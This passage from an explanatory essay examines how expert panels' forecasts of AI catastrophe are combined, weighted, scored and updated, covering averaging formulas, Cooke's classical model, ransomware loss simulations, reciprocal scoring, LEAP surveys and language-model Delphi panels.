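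### Three averages of the same ten answers

Suppose ten members put the probability of an AI catastrophe at 0.01%, 0.1%, 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 50%. The mean is the sum of the answers divided by ten. The median is the midpoint between the fifth and sixth answers. For the geometric mean of odds, the organisers convert each probability *p* into odds, *p* / (1 − *p*), so 50% becomes 1 and 10% becomes about 0.11. They then multiply the ten odds and take the tenth root, which is 0.0095. Converting this back to a probability gives 0.0095 / 1.0095, or 0.94%.

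| | All ten members | Without the member at 50% | Without the member at 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 7.0% | 2.2% | 7.7% |
| Median | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.94% | 0.56% | 1.6% |

One person's answer accounts for five of the mean's seven percentage points. The median would be the same if that person had said 3%. The geometric mean depends on ratios, so very low answers affect it as much as very high ones. If the lowest member said one in a million instead of 0.01%, the geometric mean would fall to 0.60%, while the mean would still be 7.0%. A single answer of zero would make the geometric mean zero. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (Williams, Wilson and Wilson, 2020) avoids geometric averages partly for this reason.

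The right formula depends on why the members disagree. The mean is right if exactly one member's account of the world is correct and each is equally likely to be that one. The blog post *Average probabilities, not log odds* imagines someone who hears 1% from one expert and 10% from another and doesn't know which to trust. If exactly one expert is right, and each is equally likely to be, the answer is the mean, 5.5%. The geometric mean of odds would give 3.2%.

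The geometric mean makes more sense if the experts all weigh the same sort of evidence but overestimate or underestimate its strength by some factor. *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (2021) describes it as averaging the experts' evidence. The median suits a panel in which outlying answers probably come from mistakes, such as misreading the question or misplacing a decimal point.

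Panels on AI catastrophe seem closer to the situation that favours the mean. In the adversarial collaboration, sceptics and worried participants understood each other's arguments and still disagreed about how the world works, so their forecasts look more like the products of rival accounts than noisy readings of the same evidence. But the mean gives every member equal weight, and they may not all deserve it.

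### When one answer decides the matter

A government is considering a safeguard that would prevent the catastrophe and cost 3% of the loss the catastrophe would cause. On average, the safeguard is worth buying if the probability of catastrophe is above 3%. The government would buy it if it used the panel's mean, but not if it used the median or geometric mean. Without the member who answered 50%, the government wouldn't buy it under any of the three formulas.

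The government can instead ask how seriously to take that member. The other nine average 2.2%. If the government gives the tenth member a chance *w* of being right, its own probability is

*w* × 50% + (1 − *w*) × 2.2%,

which passes 3% once *w* is above about 1.7%. An adviser who reports only the median is therefore leaving out a view that should settle the decision even if it has only a one-in-fifty chance of being right.

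Ordinary tests of accuracy can miss differences between formulas for combining estimates. Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, prove that for any two probability estimates, the mean and the geometric mean of odds fall on the same side of 50%, so they score the same on a test that checks only whether each formula correctly predicted "yes" or "no". Decisions about catastrophe usually have thresholds far below 50%, where the formulas can disagree.

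### Why ten answers are worth fewer than ten

Members of Seaver's groups became more certain when they agreed, but agreement justifies greater certainty only if members have separate evidence. When their evidence heavily overlaps, *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) recommends some kind of average of their estimates.

For independent evidence, Tammet and colleagues give the formula

combined odds = odds₁ × odds₂ × (1 − π) / π,

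where π is the probability from which both members started. Suppose both started at 1% and separate discoveries moved each of them to 4%. The odds for 4% are 1 to 24, so the combined odds are 1/24 × 1/24 × 99, or 0.17, and the probability is about 15%. If both had read the same report, it would still be 4%.

Organisers who borrow methods from forecasting tournaments can move a panel's combined estimate in the wrong direction. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (2017) recounts earlier findings that the plain mean is, on average, not extreme enough. Some forecasters correct for this by "extremizing", which means pushing the combined forecast further from 50%, and this has improved tournament scores. But suppose two panel members have each seen evidence that raised their estimate from 1% to 4%. Extremizing by multiplying their average log-odds by 1.5 gives a combined estimate of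 0.8%. If their evidence was independent, the combined estimate should be above 4%.

Members of an AI risk panel are unlikely to have much independent evidence. Wilson, Farrow and colleagues (2023) point out in *Reconciliation of expert priors for quantities and events* that formal protocols give everyone the same quantitative evidence before they answer, so it is hard to defend treating their answers as independent. The formula for the value of discussion groups applies here too, with the whole panel as one group. If the errors of any two members have a correlation of 0.5, ten members are worth about 1.8 independent ones. A hundred members would be worth 1.98, and no panel, however large, would be worth more than two.

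Wilson and colleagues propose grouping experts by their rationales, so that an argument doesn't dominate the estimate just because many people repeat it. They tried this on ten synthetic answers, modelled on a real study, about the probability that a pump would fail in a flood. Eight answers in one group ranged from 33% to 49%, and the two in the other were 9% and 11%. The plain mean was 35%. Their statistical model, which treats experts in the same group as partly repeating each other, gave 30%.

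Grouping can also raise an estimate. In the panel of ten, suppose the seven lowest members all argue that nothing like this has happened before, and the three highest all rely on one argument about misaligned AI. The first group averages 0.7% and the second 21.7%. Weighting the two arguments equally gives 11.2%, compared with a mean of 7.0% across the ten members. The organisers' choice of groups can therefore change the result, so they should have someone who hasn't seen the numbers sort the rationales.

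### Weighting members by their answers to seed questions

Organisers can give more weight to members who have shown good judgement on seed questions, whose answers the organisers know or soon will. The best-known procedure is the classical model, which the mathematician Roger Cooke set out in 1991. For each seed question, members give a low, a middle and a high value, and they think the truth has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance, respectively, of falling below these values. If a member is well calibrated, about one of every 20 true values should fall below the low value, nine between the low and middle values, nine between the middle and high values, and one above the high value.

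The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated person would, by chance, do at least as badly as the member did. Organisers calculate each member's weight by multiplying this score by an informativeness score, which is higher for narrower ranges. They also drop everyone below a cut-off, which they choose to give the remaining panel the best score on the seed questions. The table applies the formula, before any cut-off, to four invented members who are equally informative.

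| Where the 20 true values fell | Calibration score | Share of the weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 9, 9, 1 | 1.00 | 58% |
| 2, 8, 8, 2 | 0.62 | 36% |
| 3, 7, 7, 3 | 0.10 | 6% |
| 5, 5, 5, 5 | 0.0001 | 0.01% |

The second and third members differ by two misses in 20 questions, yet the second gets six times the weight. The fourth, who was very overconfident, has almost no influence. Wilson and colleagues write that in real panels a very small minority of experts often gets all the weight, and in many cases a single expert does. If that happened in the panel of ten, the answer could be 0.01% or 50%, depending on who did best on the seed questions.

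Cooke's defenders can reply that one well-calibrated person is better than ten who aren't, but the evidence that his method beats equal weights is mixed. Cooke and Louis Goossens compared the two in 45 studies, and Cooke's method scored higher in 44. But *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) points out that they scored it on the same seed questions used to set the weights, with the formula the weights were designed to do well on. Williams and colleagues cite two later comparisons. One found that Cooke's method gave more informative but less well-calibrated results than equal weights, and the other found little difference.

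Wilson and colleagues ran a fairer test on the same 45 studies by leaving out each seed question in turn and predicting it from weights based on the others. The probability that their own model beat equal weights was 99.9%, but the probability that it beat Cooke's method was only 66%. This suggests that performance weights can carry over to similar new questions, but it doesn't show that one expert is enough. In one of the studies, on erosion in dams, the equally weighted panel did better than the best of its 11 experts, scoring −1.70 against −2.78 (higher is better). The individuals' ranges were too narrow, and combining them produced a wider one.

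A short test also can't separate good members from lucky ones. Williams and colleagues cite an estimate by Fergus Bolger and Gene Rowe that it would take 1,546 judgements to detect a difference of 0.1 in calibration. Most panels use 10 to 20 seed questions.

Seed questions whose answers share a cause make this worse. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, estimates that in three social-science studies, 18 to 21 seed questions carried only as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones. The usual score is calculated as if the questions were independent, so a single surprise can make a well-calibrated expert look badly calibrated. In Calleo's simulations, a test that should have rejected 5% of perfectly calibrated experts rejected up to 68%.

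### Seed questions for a panel on AI catastrophe

The most obvious seed questions for an AI panel are about benchmark scores, and they have this problem. If AI progress speeds up unexpectedly, someone who was wrong about one benchmark will probably be wrong about all of them. Calleo calculates that if every pair of seed questions has a correlation of at least 0.25, no number of them is worth more than about 15 independent ones. Organisers should therefore spread their questions over several subjects.

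Williams and colleagues pass on advice to prefer predictions to questions about the past, and questions from the experts' own field to ones from neighbouring fields. A Delphi that lasts three months could ask in the first round about things that will be known by the third:

- the best score that any AI model will have reached on a named benchmark
- the number of ransomware victims that criminal groups will list on their websites in a given month
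- the number of AI incidents that a public database will add
- the share of models that will pass a safety test whose results are due for publication

Questions about the past could cover accidents at biological laboratories or losses from earlier cyberattacks. These are easier to write, but members working from home can look up the answers. The organisers could avoid this by asking about unpublished test results, if a company or government institute agreed to share them.

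All these questions are about quantities, because Cooke's method scores ranges. The main question on a catastrophe panel is the probability of a single event, so a member could earn a high weight for sensible ranges and then answer that question poorly. Good scores on ordinary quantities may also be a poor guide to skill on rare events. Until there is evidence that they predict such skill, organisers would be wise to publish the equally weighted result beside the weighted one and to limit any member's weight, for instance to a quarter of the total.

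### From separate steps to an annual loss

The nine experts in SaferAI's ransomware study never estimated the total damage themselves. Murray and colleagues calculated it from their answers in four stages:

1. Each expert estimated every factor, giving the chance of success at each step on the assumption that the attackers had succeeded at the previous one.
2. The researchers fitted a probability distribution to each answer, so that an expert's best estimate became its peak and the stated bounds and confidence set its width.
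3. A computer picked one expert at random, drew a value from each of that expert's distributions, and combined the values into an annual loss.
4. It repeated this many times to produce a distribution of losses.

Drawing all the values from one expert at a time makes a large difference to the result. Suppose an attack has three steps, and one expert gives each step a 20% chance while another gives each 80%. Their probabilities for the whole attack are 0.8% and 51.2%, with a mean of 26%. If the computer instead took each step's value from a randomly chosen expert, the mean would be 50% for each step and 12.5% for the whole attack. It would also produce many combinations that neither expert believes.

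For quantities such as the number of criminal groups, Murray and colleagues used a curve called the PERT distribution, whose mean is

(lowest + 4 × peak + highest) / 6.

With a lowest value of 10 groups, a peak of 40 and a highest value of 100, the mean is 45. The curve stops at 100, so the simulation can never produce more than 100 groups. Such a limit may not matter much for the number of groups, but it can matter more for damage, because a few enormous attacks can account for much of the total. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that they probably underestimate such extremes, and recommend modelling them separately.

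They also leave out some links between factors. If attacks turn out to be easier than an expert thought, more groups will probably attempt them. Suppose each group makes one attempt, and an expert thinks it equally likely that 25 groups will try with a 5% chance of success or that 75 will try with a 15% chance. The expected number of successes is 6.25, but if the computer draws the number of groups and the success rate independently, the average is 5, which is a fifth too low.

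Errors multiply along this chain, as they do whenever an event is split into steps. Suppose there are really 50 groups that each make 20 attacks a year, with a 10% success rate and $100,000 of damage per success, for a total of $10 million a year. An expert who is 30% too high on all four factors would estimate $28.6 million, and one who is 30% too low would estimate $2.4 million. With ten factors, the first expert's estimate would be almost 14 times too high. If the errors were unrelated, many would cancel out, and the ten-factor estimate would typically be off by a factor of about 2.3. But an expert who generally overrates AI is likely to err in the same direction every time, so organisers shouldn't count on errors cancelling.

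The experts' combined results were very lopsided. Murray and colleagues report that the headline figure, the mean increase in risk, was above the middle half of the simulated results, so at least three quarters of the simulations gave a lower figure. As in the panel of ten, a minority of high values pulls up the mean. Readers of such a study also need the median and, ideally, each expert's result, which would show whether the high values come from all nine experts or from one.

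### Whether members know how unsure they should be

The simulation relies on the ranges that experts give, so Murray and colleagues checked whether those ranges were sensible. For each expert, they compared the width of the range with the distance between that expert's best estimate and the group's mean. They reasoned that experts should be less certain when their estimates are far from those of equally well-informed colleagues. The correlation between width and distance averaged only 0.38 and ranged from 0.08 to 0.8 across experts, so some experts were evidently about as confident when their estimates were far from the group's mean as when they were close to it.

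This is weak evidence about who was overconfident. An expert may be far from the group because they know something the others don't, and the group may be wrong, as Murray and colleagues recognise. The measure subtracts the lowest plausible value from the highest, but experts chose their own confidence levels, so the widths aren't directly comparable. Large quantities also tend to have both wide ranges and large disagreements, which could produce a correlation even if nobody thought about their colleagues' views.

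The result is evidence against giving more weight to members with narrow ranges. Cooke's method gives them more weight only if they are also well calibrated, and the ransomware study had no seed questions to measure calibration.

### Reporting a range instead

Some researchers think that no formula can produce a useful single probability when hardly anyone knows anything. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a paper for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, compares AI risk to a six-sided die with only three sides visible, one with a star and two blank. At least one side in six has a star, and at most four in six do. Lohn calls the first number Belief, the strength of the evidence for an outcome, and the second Plausibility, what remains after subtracting the evidence against it. The gap between them, three sides in six, is ignorance. Someone who had to give a single probability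 might say one third, because one of the three visible sides has a star, but this would hide how much is unknown.

Lohn suggests that experts divide 100% between certainty that a catastrophe will happen, certainty that it won't, and ignorance. The probability is then the first number divided by the sum of the first two. The worried group's 25% in the adversarial collaboration could mean 25% for, 75% against and no ignorance. It could also mean 0.1% for, 0.3% against and 99.6% ignorance. In the second case, a tiny amount of new evidence that lowered the 0.3% to 0.1% would double the probability to 50%.

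Sceptics and worried participants could agree about the strength of the evidence for catastrophe. Lohn shows that both groups could put it at 0.05%, and the sceptics could still give catastrophe a probability of 0.1% and the worried participants 25%, if the sceptics saw much more evidence against it. Nobody asked them, so this is only a possibility. Lohn's proposal would find out by adding just two questions, one about how strong the evidence for the outcome is and one about how strong the evidence against it is.

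Combining such answers is harder than collecting them. Lohn gives the example of two independent experts who are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe. If they assign the rest to ignorance, their combined Belief is 32% and their combined Plausibility is 100%. If they assign the rest to certainty that there will be no catastrophe, one standard rule gives 4.2% for both Belief and Plausibility, while another gives a Belief of 3% and a Plausibility of 32%. Multiplying the experts' odds, on the assumption that both started at 50%, also gives 4.2%. If both had started at 1%, Tammet and colleagues' formula would give 81%. Lohn calls the variety of results an important shortcoming and accepts that Belief and Plausibility are no easier to estimate accurately than probabilities.

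The main reply is that decision-makers need numbers. In their paper on method, Murray and colleagues give the example of US aviation rules, which require failures that would prevent a safe landing to occur less than once in a billion flight hours. A regulator can't compare an AI model with a limit like that if the panel reports only that the risk is plausible. Murray and colleagues considered methods based on ranges of probabilities but set them aside because they can require a lot of computation. This practical objection is not a defence of single figures.

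Ranges can also be too wide to use. Under the second reading of the worried group's 25%, Plausibility is 99.7%. A government that banned anything with a Plausibility above 1% would have to ban nearly every poorly understood technology, and one that acted only when Belief was above 1% would ignore the risk. Someone still has to choose a point within the range or a rule for acting on it. That choice is a judgement about how cautious to be, and elected officials are better placed to make it than a panel's organisers.

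Organisers can make that judgement easier by reporting which decisions depend on it. In the panel of ten, a safeguard is worth buying under all three averages if it costs less than 0.94% of the loss it prevents, and under none of them if it costs more than 7.0%. The government has to decide how much to trust the member who said 50% only when the cost falls between those limits.

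## Checking a panel whose forecasts cannot be scored

A government deciding how far to trust one panel member's 50% would normally look at that person's record. Weather forecasters build up a record within months, but for rare events it takes much longer. Suppose that events one forecaster puts at 1% happen 1% of the time, while events another puts at 1% happen 3% of the time. After 100 such questions each, the organisers can expect one event for the first forecaster and three for the second, and luck could easily reverse the order. After 300, they can expect three and nine. If they then fail anyone with seven or more events, they will wrongly fail about 3% of forecasters like the first and catch about 80% of those like the second. Telling 0.1% from 0.3% equally well would take 3,000 independent questions.

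Forecasts of human extinction can only ever be checked against one outcome. The tournament's medians for extinction from AI by 2100 were 0.38% among superforecasters and 3% among AI specialists. Telling which figure is closer would take about 100 independent copies of this century. If humanity is alive in 2100, someone who had given each group an even chance of being right would raise the superforecasters' chance only to 50.7%. A prize for accuracy doesn't help, because nobody can collect it after an extinction. A forecaster who wants the money should therefore answer 0%, whatever they believe.

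The MIT Delphi could still be hard to score, even though its five-year period ends in late 2030 and its definition of catastrophe includes a loss of $100 billion. Its 18 highest estimates add up to at least 2.2 expected catastrophes, whether or not the risks are independent. But the panel could be right even if none happens, because the same estimates imply a 78.5% chance of no catastrophe if the risks are fully nested. The estimates also assume that nobody adds safeguards, so a single new law would give the panel's defenders a reason not to count the result.

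### Accuracy on near-term questions

Organisers can instead score members on questions that resolve within a few years, and hope that those who do well are also right about catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute did this with the 38 of the 172 tournament questions that have resolved so far. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual result on the four questions about AI progress, which both groups underestimated.

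| Result | Specialists | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |

If the four results were independent, the ratios would multiply to about 65 to 1 in favour of the specialists' expectations. But all four reflect the same advances in language models, so together they may be little stronger evidence than a single question, which has a ratio of between two and four to one.

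Other scorings mostly found errors in the same direction. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recounts an experiment that Jacob Steinhardt ran from 2021 to 2023, in which machine learning researchers and superforecasters both expected too little progress on benchmarks. Only the researchers had improved by the second year. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against the previous 18 months and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most. The leaders of AI companies had expected slightly too much. Forecasts for 2025 alone were more accurate. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecast was about right or fairly close on four benchmarks, but 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, the source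 of the hacking exercises in SaferAI's malware pilot.

Forecasters underestimated AI on these questions about test scores, but in another study they overestimated its practical effects, so the underestimates alone don't justify raising a panel's risk estimates. The non-profit organisation Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete three laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. About half, chosen at random, could use language models as well as the internet. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, had asked 77 forecasters to predict the result. The median forecast was that 27% of novices with language models would complete all three tasks, compared with 12% of those without. The actual figures were 5.2% and 6.6%, a difference that could be due to chance. Virologists, who know the work best, had the least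 accurate median forecasts, at 40% with language models and 30% without, although the differences between groups of forecasters weren't statistically significant.

Accuracy on the tournament's short-term questions was unrelated to views of long-term risk, so neither the sceptics nor the worried participants can claim that better forecasters agree with them. This is only weak evidence that skill doesn't matter, because most of the 38 questions had nothing to do with AI, and many rewarded people for expecting little change. Individual forecasters did no better than a rule that predicted no change or one that extended the current trend. Someone who always expects the world to go on as before will do well on such questions but will be wrong about a catastrophe if one comes. The errors also varied by subject. Specialists and superforecasters were both too optimistic about climate technology, specialists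 more so. Specialists expected machines to be capturing 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 and superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the true figure was 0.01 million.

A good overall record can hide such differences. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions. The forecasts generally matched how often events happened but were biased in some of the most consequential areas.

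The tournament's next large group of questions resolves in 2030. One asks whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Specialists put the probability at 9% and superforecasters at 1%. The answers to these questions will provide more evidence about AI, but still little about whether it kills anyone.

### Rewarding members for predicting each other

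If nobody will ever learn the true answer, organisers can reward members for predicting what other skilled forecasters say, which can be checked. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) divide people with good forecasting records into two groups that can't communicate. Each member predicts the other group's median, and the prize shrinks as the squared distance between the prediction and that median grows. The tournament used reciprocal scoring for its long-run questions.

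The method relies on members expecting the other group to work hard and reason well. If they expect this, their best guess at its median is whatever careful work suggests. *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains this as a Schelling point, an answer people converge on when they want to match but can't talk to each other.

People who are rewarded for agreeing can converge on a wrong answer. Karger and colleagues imagine three forecasters who estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century and win a prize only if their answers match. They could all say zero without doing any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. Each answer is stable because anyone who deviates loses the prize. Karger and colleagues propose including at least one forecaster whom the others know to be conscientious. On AI risk, even conscientious people might settle on a number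 they all know, such as the 5% that appears in many earlier estimates.

Their mathematical model also shows how the prize could encourage conformity. A member who cares about both the truth and the prize should answer

(*a* × own estimate + *b* × expected median of the others) / (*a* + *b*),

where *a* is how much the member cares about the truth and *b* is the size of the prize. The model assumes that members have no reason to expect the others to differ from them, so the two estimates are equal and the answer is honest. But worried AI researchers know that most forecasters disagree with them. One who believes 10%, expects a median of 2%, and gives the prize three times as much weight as the truth should answer 4%. One who cares only about the prize should answer 2%.

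Private information has the same problem. Karger and colleagues calculate that if each of 50 people on the other team has a 10% chance of finding some fact, the chance that they all miss it is only 0.5%, so a member who knows it should take it into account. For an unpublished result from inside an AI company, each person's chance might be 0.1%. The chance that the whole team misses it would then be 95%, and an employee who wants the prize should leave the result out of their forecast, even though it is the most useful information they have.

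The researchers tested the method in June 2021 on questions that resolved within a month, about topics such as COVID-19 cases, oil prices and the weather. They randomly assigned 1,284 people to a prize for accuracy, a prize for matching a panel of superforecasters, or a lottery that ignored their forecasts. Compared with the lottery, the matching prize improved people's middle estimates almost as much as the accuracy prize did. When the researchers also scored the high and low ends of people's ranges, the matching prize produced only about two thirds as much improvement as the accuracy prize. This is a concern for forecasts of catastrophe, which depend on judging extremes.

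A second study shows that two independent teams can agree and still share a large error. Two teams of experienced forecasters predicted how 13 policies would affect American deaths from COVID-19, and their rankings of the policies were very similar, with a correlation of 0.83. In August 2020, they also predicted deaths without any new policy. Their combined median for 2020 was 280,000, but the actual number was about 379,000. For 2021 they expected about 110,000 deaths, but there had been 317,000 by the end of September.

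The five AI specialists in the tournament who best predicted others' forecasts gave a median of only 0.24% for extinction from AI. They may have been better forecasters, or their unusually low estimates may have made sceptical participants easier to predict, since people often assume that others think as they do. Organisers could ask every member for both a private estimate and a prediction of the other group's median, and reward only the prediction. A member could then report a private estimate of 10% and predict a median of 2% without losing money.

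### Warning signs

Another substitute is to ask how the risk would change if some nearer event happened, and then watch for that event. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, a panel of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters estimated the risk that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert said 0.3%. The institute also asked about 13 capabilities that AI models might gain. One was matching the best of five teams of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments. The median expert put the risk at 1.5% if models could do that by early 2026.

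Most of the panel expected AI to match the top team only after 2030. In April 2025, a few months after the survey, the institute and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model already did. An expert who gave both median answers must have thought there was at most a 20% chance of this by early 2026, because a 20% chance of a 1.5% risk accounts for the whole 0.3%. On the experts' own reasoning, the headline figure of 0.3% was five times too low by the time the institute published it.

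A later survey suggests that experts don't revise their estimates this mechanically. Parry and colleagues questioned their 77 forecasters at least four months after o3 had matched the virologists, and the median risk for 2028 was again 0.3%. Their question also counted outbreaks that cost at least $1 trillion, which should have raised the figure, if anything.

There are several possible reasons. The second panel had different members. Safeguards may have improved, and the first panel's experts had expected them to help a great deal. Those experts put the risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, but at 0.4% if AI companies and sellers of synthetic DNA also took precautions. Or the test may have seemed less alarming once a model had passed it and no epidemic had followed. The institute could find out by asking the original 46 experts again.

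Readers can also easily mistake a conditional estimate for a causal one. In an example from Karger and colleagues, forecasters might expect more COVID-19 deaths with a mask mandate than without one, because governments are more likely to impose a mandate when many people are dying. Similarly, if AI passed a virology test by early 2026, AI probably improved quickly in general. Some of the increase from 0.3% to 1.5% may therefore come from other abilities, and preventing models from learning virology wouldn't remove that part.

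Warning signs are more useful if organisers record in advance how each member expects to react and later check whether they did. Parry and colleagues asked their forecasters how different results of the laboratory trial would change their estimates of the risk. Three months later, 65 of them answered again, knowing the real result. Twenty-six lowered their estimate, 30 kept it and nine raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Comparing each person's predicted and actual revisions would show who follows their own stated reasoning, but not whether their estimates are right.

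### How quickly estimates age

The MIT Delphi's last answers were about seven months old when Saeri and colleagues published them in June 2026.

Forecasts can go out of date even faster. METR, which tests AI models, measures the length of software task that a model can complete 80% of the time, in hours of a human expert's work. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports on a survey that opened on 20 April 2026, when the record was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR put a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes, so more than four fifths of the expected increase had already happened.

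An estimate with a fixed end date also becomes outdated as time passes. If the Delphi's 21.5% estimate for dangerous capabilities is spread evenly over five years and the first year passes without a catastrophe, the probability for the remaining four years is about 18%. Faster progress in AI could raise that figure. Readers in late 2026 can't tell which effect is larger without asking the panel again.

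The best evidence on how views change comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the institute surveys every month. According to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public answered in August and September 2025. In spring 2026 the institute repeated a question for the first time, asking how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-level scale, with electricity at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. Since summer 2025, the experts' average had risen from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The institute compared only people who had answered both times, so members who left can't explain the change.

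These changes are small given how much AI improved over the nine months. General expectations may go out of date more slowly than forecasts about particular tests, perhaps because people had already allowed for rapid progress, or because they are slow to revise. Some participants moved more than the averages suggest, with 15% going up by more than one level and 11% going down by more than one.

LEAP has since asked its experts about catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives their median probabilities, from May and June 2026, that AI will cause the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period.

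| AI progress up to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

To combine the two rows, readers need to know how likely rapid progress is. The institute's first LEAP report described its panel's forecast as a 23% chance of rapid progress by 2030. The forum post *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's…* (2025) pointed out that the survey had actually asked what percentage of panel members would choose "rapid" as the best description at the end of 2030. Someone certain that 23 in every 100 members would choose it would answer 23%, while seeing no chance that a majority would. The institute corrected its wording. Letting the panel vote on what happened makes it possible to score vague questions, but the score then depends on who is still on the panel in 2030.

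The Delphi can also be checked now, against LEAP's results. LEAP's median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage in a single event by 2050, with a quarter of that probability, or roughly 15%, falling before about 2031. The Delphi panel gave 21.5% for nearly the same period to just one of its 24 risks, even though its threshold for deaths was 20,000 times higher. The Delphi's use of means, its assumption of no new safeguards, and its inclusion of harms such as the collapse of democracy may explain part of the difference, but anyone who quotes one of these figures should know about the other.

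Repeating a whole Delphi every year would be expensive, but organisers could name a test in advance and put two or three questions to some of the same members whenever a model passes it. If members' revisions have a standard deviation of ten percentage points, asking 50 of them again would measure the average change to within about three points. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* describes LEAP's next wave, which was about AI's benefits and so didn't update the estimates of catastrophe.

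### Whether governments should use the numbers

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should ignore estimates of this risk. An insurer can calculate the risk of a car accident from past accidents, and an astronomer can calculate the risk of an asteroid impact partly from physics. Forecasters of human extinction from AI have neither past cases nor an accepted theory. They have to rely on personal judgement, and nobody can measure how good people are at judging events of this kind. Expressing that judgement as a number makes it look more scientific than it is. Narayanan and Kapoor add that a state shouldn't restrict people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

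The evidence from panels largely supports them on the absolute level of risk. Changing the format of the question changed the public's median estimate by a factor of 600,000, and after months of debate the estimates of sceptical and worried participants still differed more than 100-fold. None of the substitutes for scoring closes that gap. Counting the harm AI has done so far doesn't help either, because, as the blogger titotal points out in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, a trend based on past deaths from AI would probably give a very low risk of extinction, but only for today's technology.

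Molly Hickman of the forecasting platform Metaculus replies in *A case for nuanced risk assessment* that probabilities make people accountable, because others can track who is consistently right about AI progress. This is a good reason to ask for near-term forecasts, but it doesn't justify trusting the extinction estimates, because accuracy in the tournament's short-term forecasts had no clear connection with views on long-term risk.

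Karger's reply, in the interview Rodriguez and Harris published, is stronger. He argues that politicians who debate AI already assume the risk is either large enough to matter or too small to, but rarely say what figure they have in mind. Asking for a number makes that assumption visible, so others can challenge it. He compares this to the surveys of expected inflation that economists have run since the 1960s. The comparison is generous, because economists find out every year what inflation was. Karger accepts that there is less evidence so far that such forecasts are useful to policymakers, who find it easier to act on an explanation than on a number from strangers.

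If nobody can show whether the risk is 5% or 0.001%, a government that does nothing is also relying on a guess. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend choosing policies that would be worthwhile even if the risk were negligible. A duty to report serious AI accidents would probably qualify, and the reports would give later panels some of the evidence they now lack. A ban on publishing the most capable models would be much harder to justify in this way, because it would do more harm than good if the risk is negligible but could be well worth it at 5%. A government considering such a ban has to estimate the probability, and it should ask for the panel's reasons as well as its number.

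## Panels made of language models

Repeating a human panel every time AI improves is expensive and slow. SaferAI's nine-expert study of a single ransomware scenario cost $10,000 and took eight weeks, according to *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, the organisation's later summary of its work. Language models can play the experts for a few dollars in about ten minutes. They don't drop out between rounds, and no member has a reputation that might sway the others. But simulated members can still misread questions and give way to a majority, and they often agree only because they are copies of the same model.

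### How a simulated Delphi works

In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) simulate a panel by giving a language model five invented profiles, including a malware analyst, a former intelligence officer and a compliance officer. Each panel member is a separate run of the same model. The run receives one profile, the question and the evidence, and produces an estimate and a rationale. Another run acts as mediator and writes the summary that members see before the next round, without recommending a figure. The aggregate is the mean of the estimates from the last round.

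Organisers can also decide which of its earlier answers each model sees. In SaferAI's malware pilot, one expert openly used the previous answer as the starting point for the next. A model that can't see its earlier answers can't do this, but its answers may contradict each other.

Nobody can check an estimate of future crime, so Lorenz and Fritz looked for failures that would rule a panel out. A reliable panel should be accurate on similar questions with known answers, and it should do worse when the organisers remove useful evidence. They treated agreement with human panels only as supporting evidence.

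### Accuracy on hacking benchmarks

For the questions with known answers, the researchers used three benchmarks of hacking ability, each with published success rates for ten or more AI agents. They hid one result at a time and asked panels run on GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 to estimate it from the other results and a description of each agent. The correlation between estimated and actual rates was 0.87 to 0.95 in the paper's first version, from February 2026, and 0.91 to 0.98 in a revised version. On Cybench, the estimates were off by less than five percentage points on average. When the models had to give the rates without seeing any other results, they were off by 13 to 19 points, so the panels' estimates weren't simply memorized scores.

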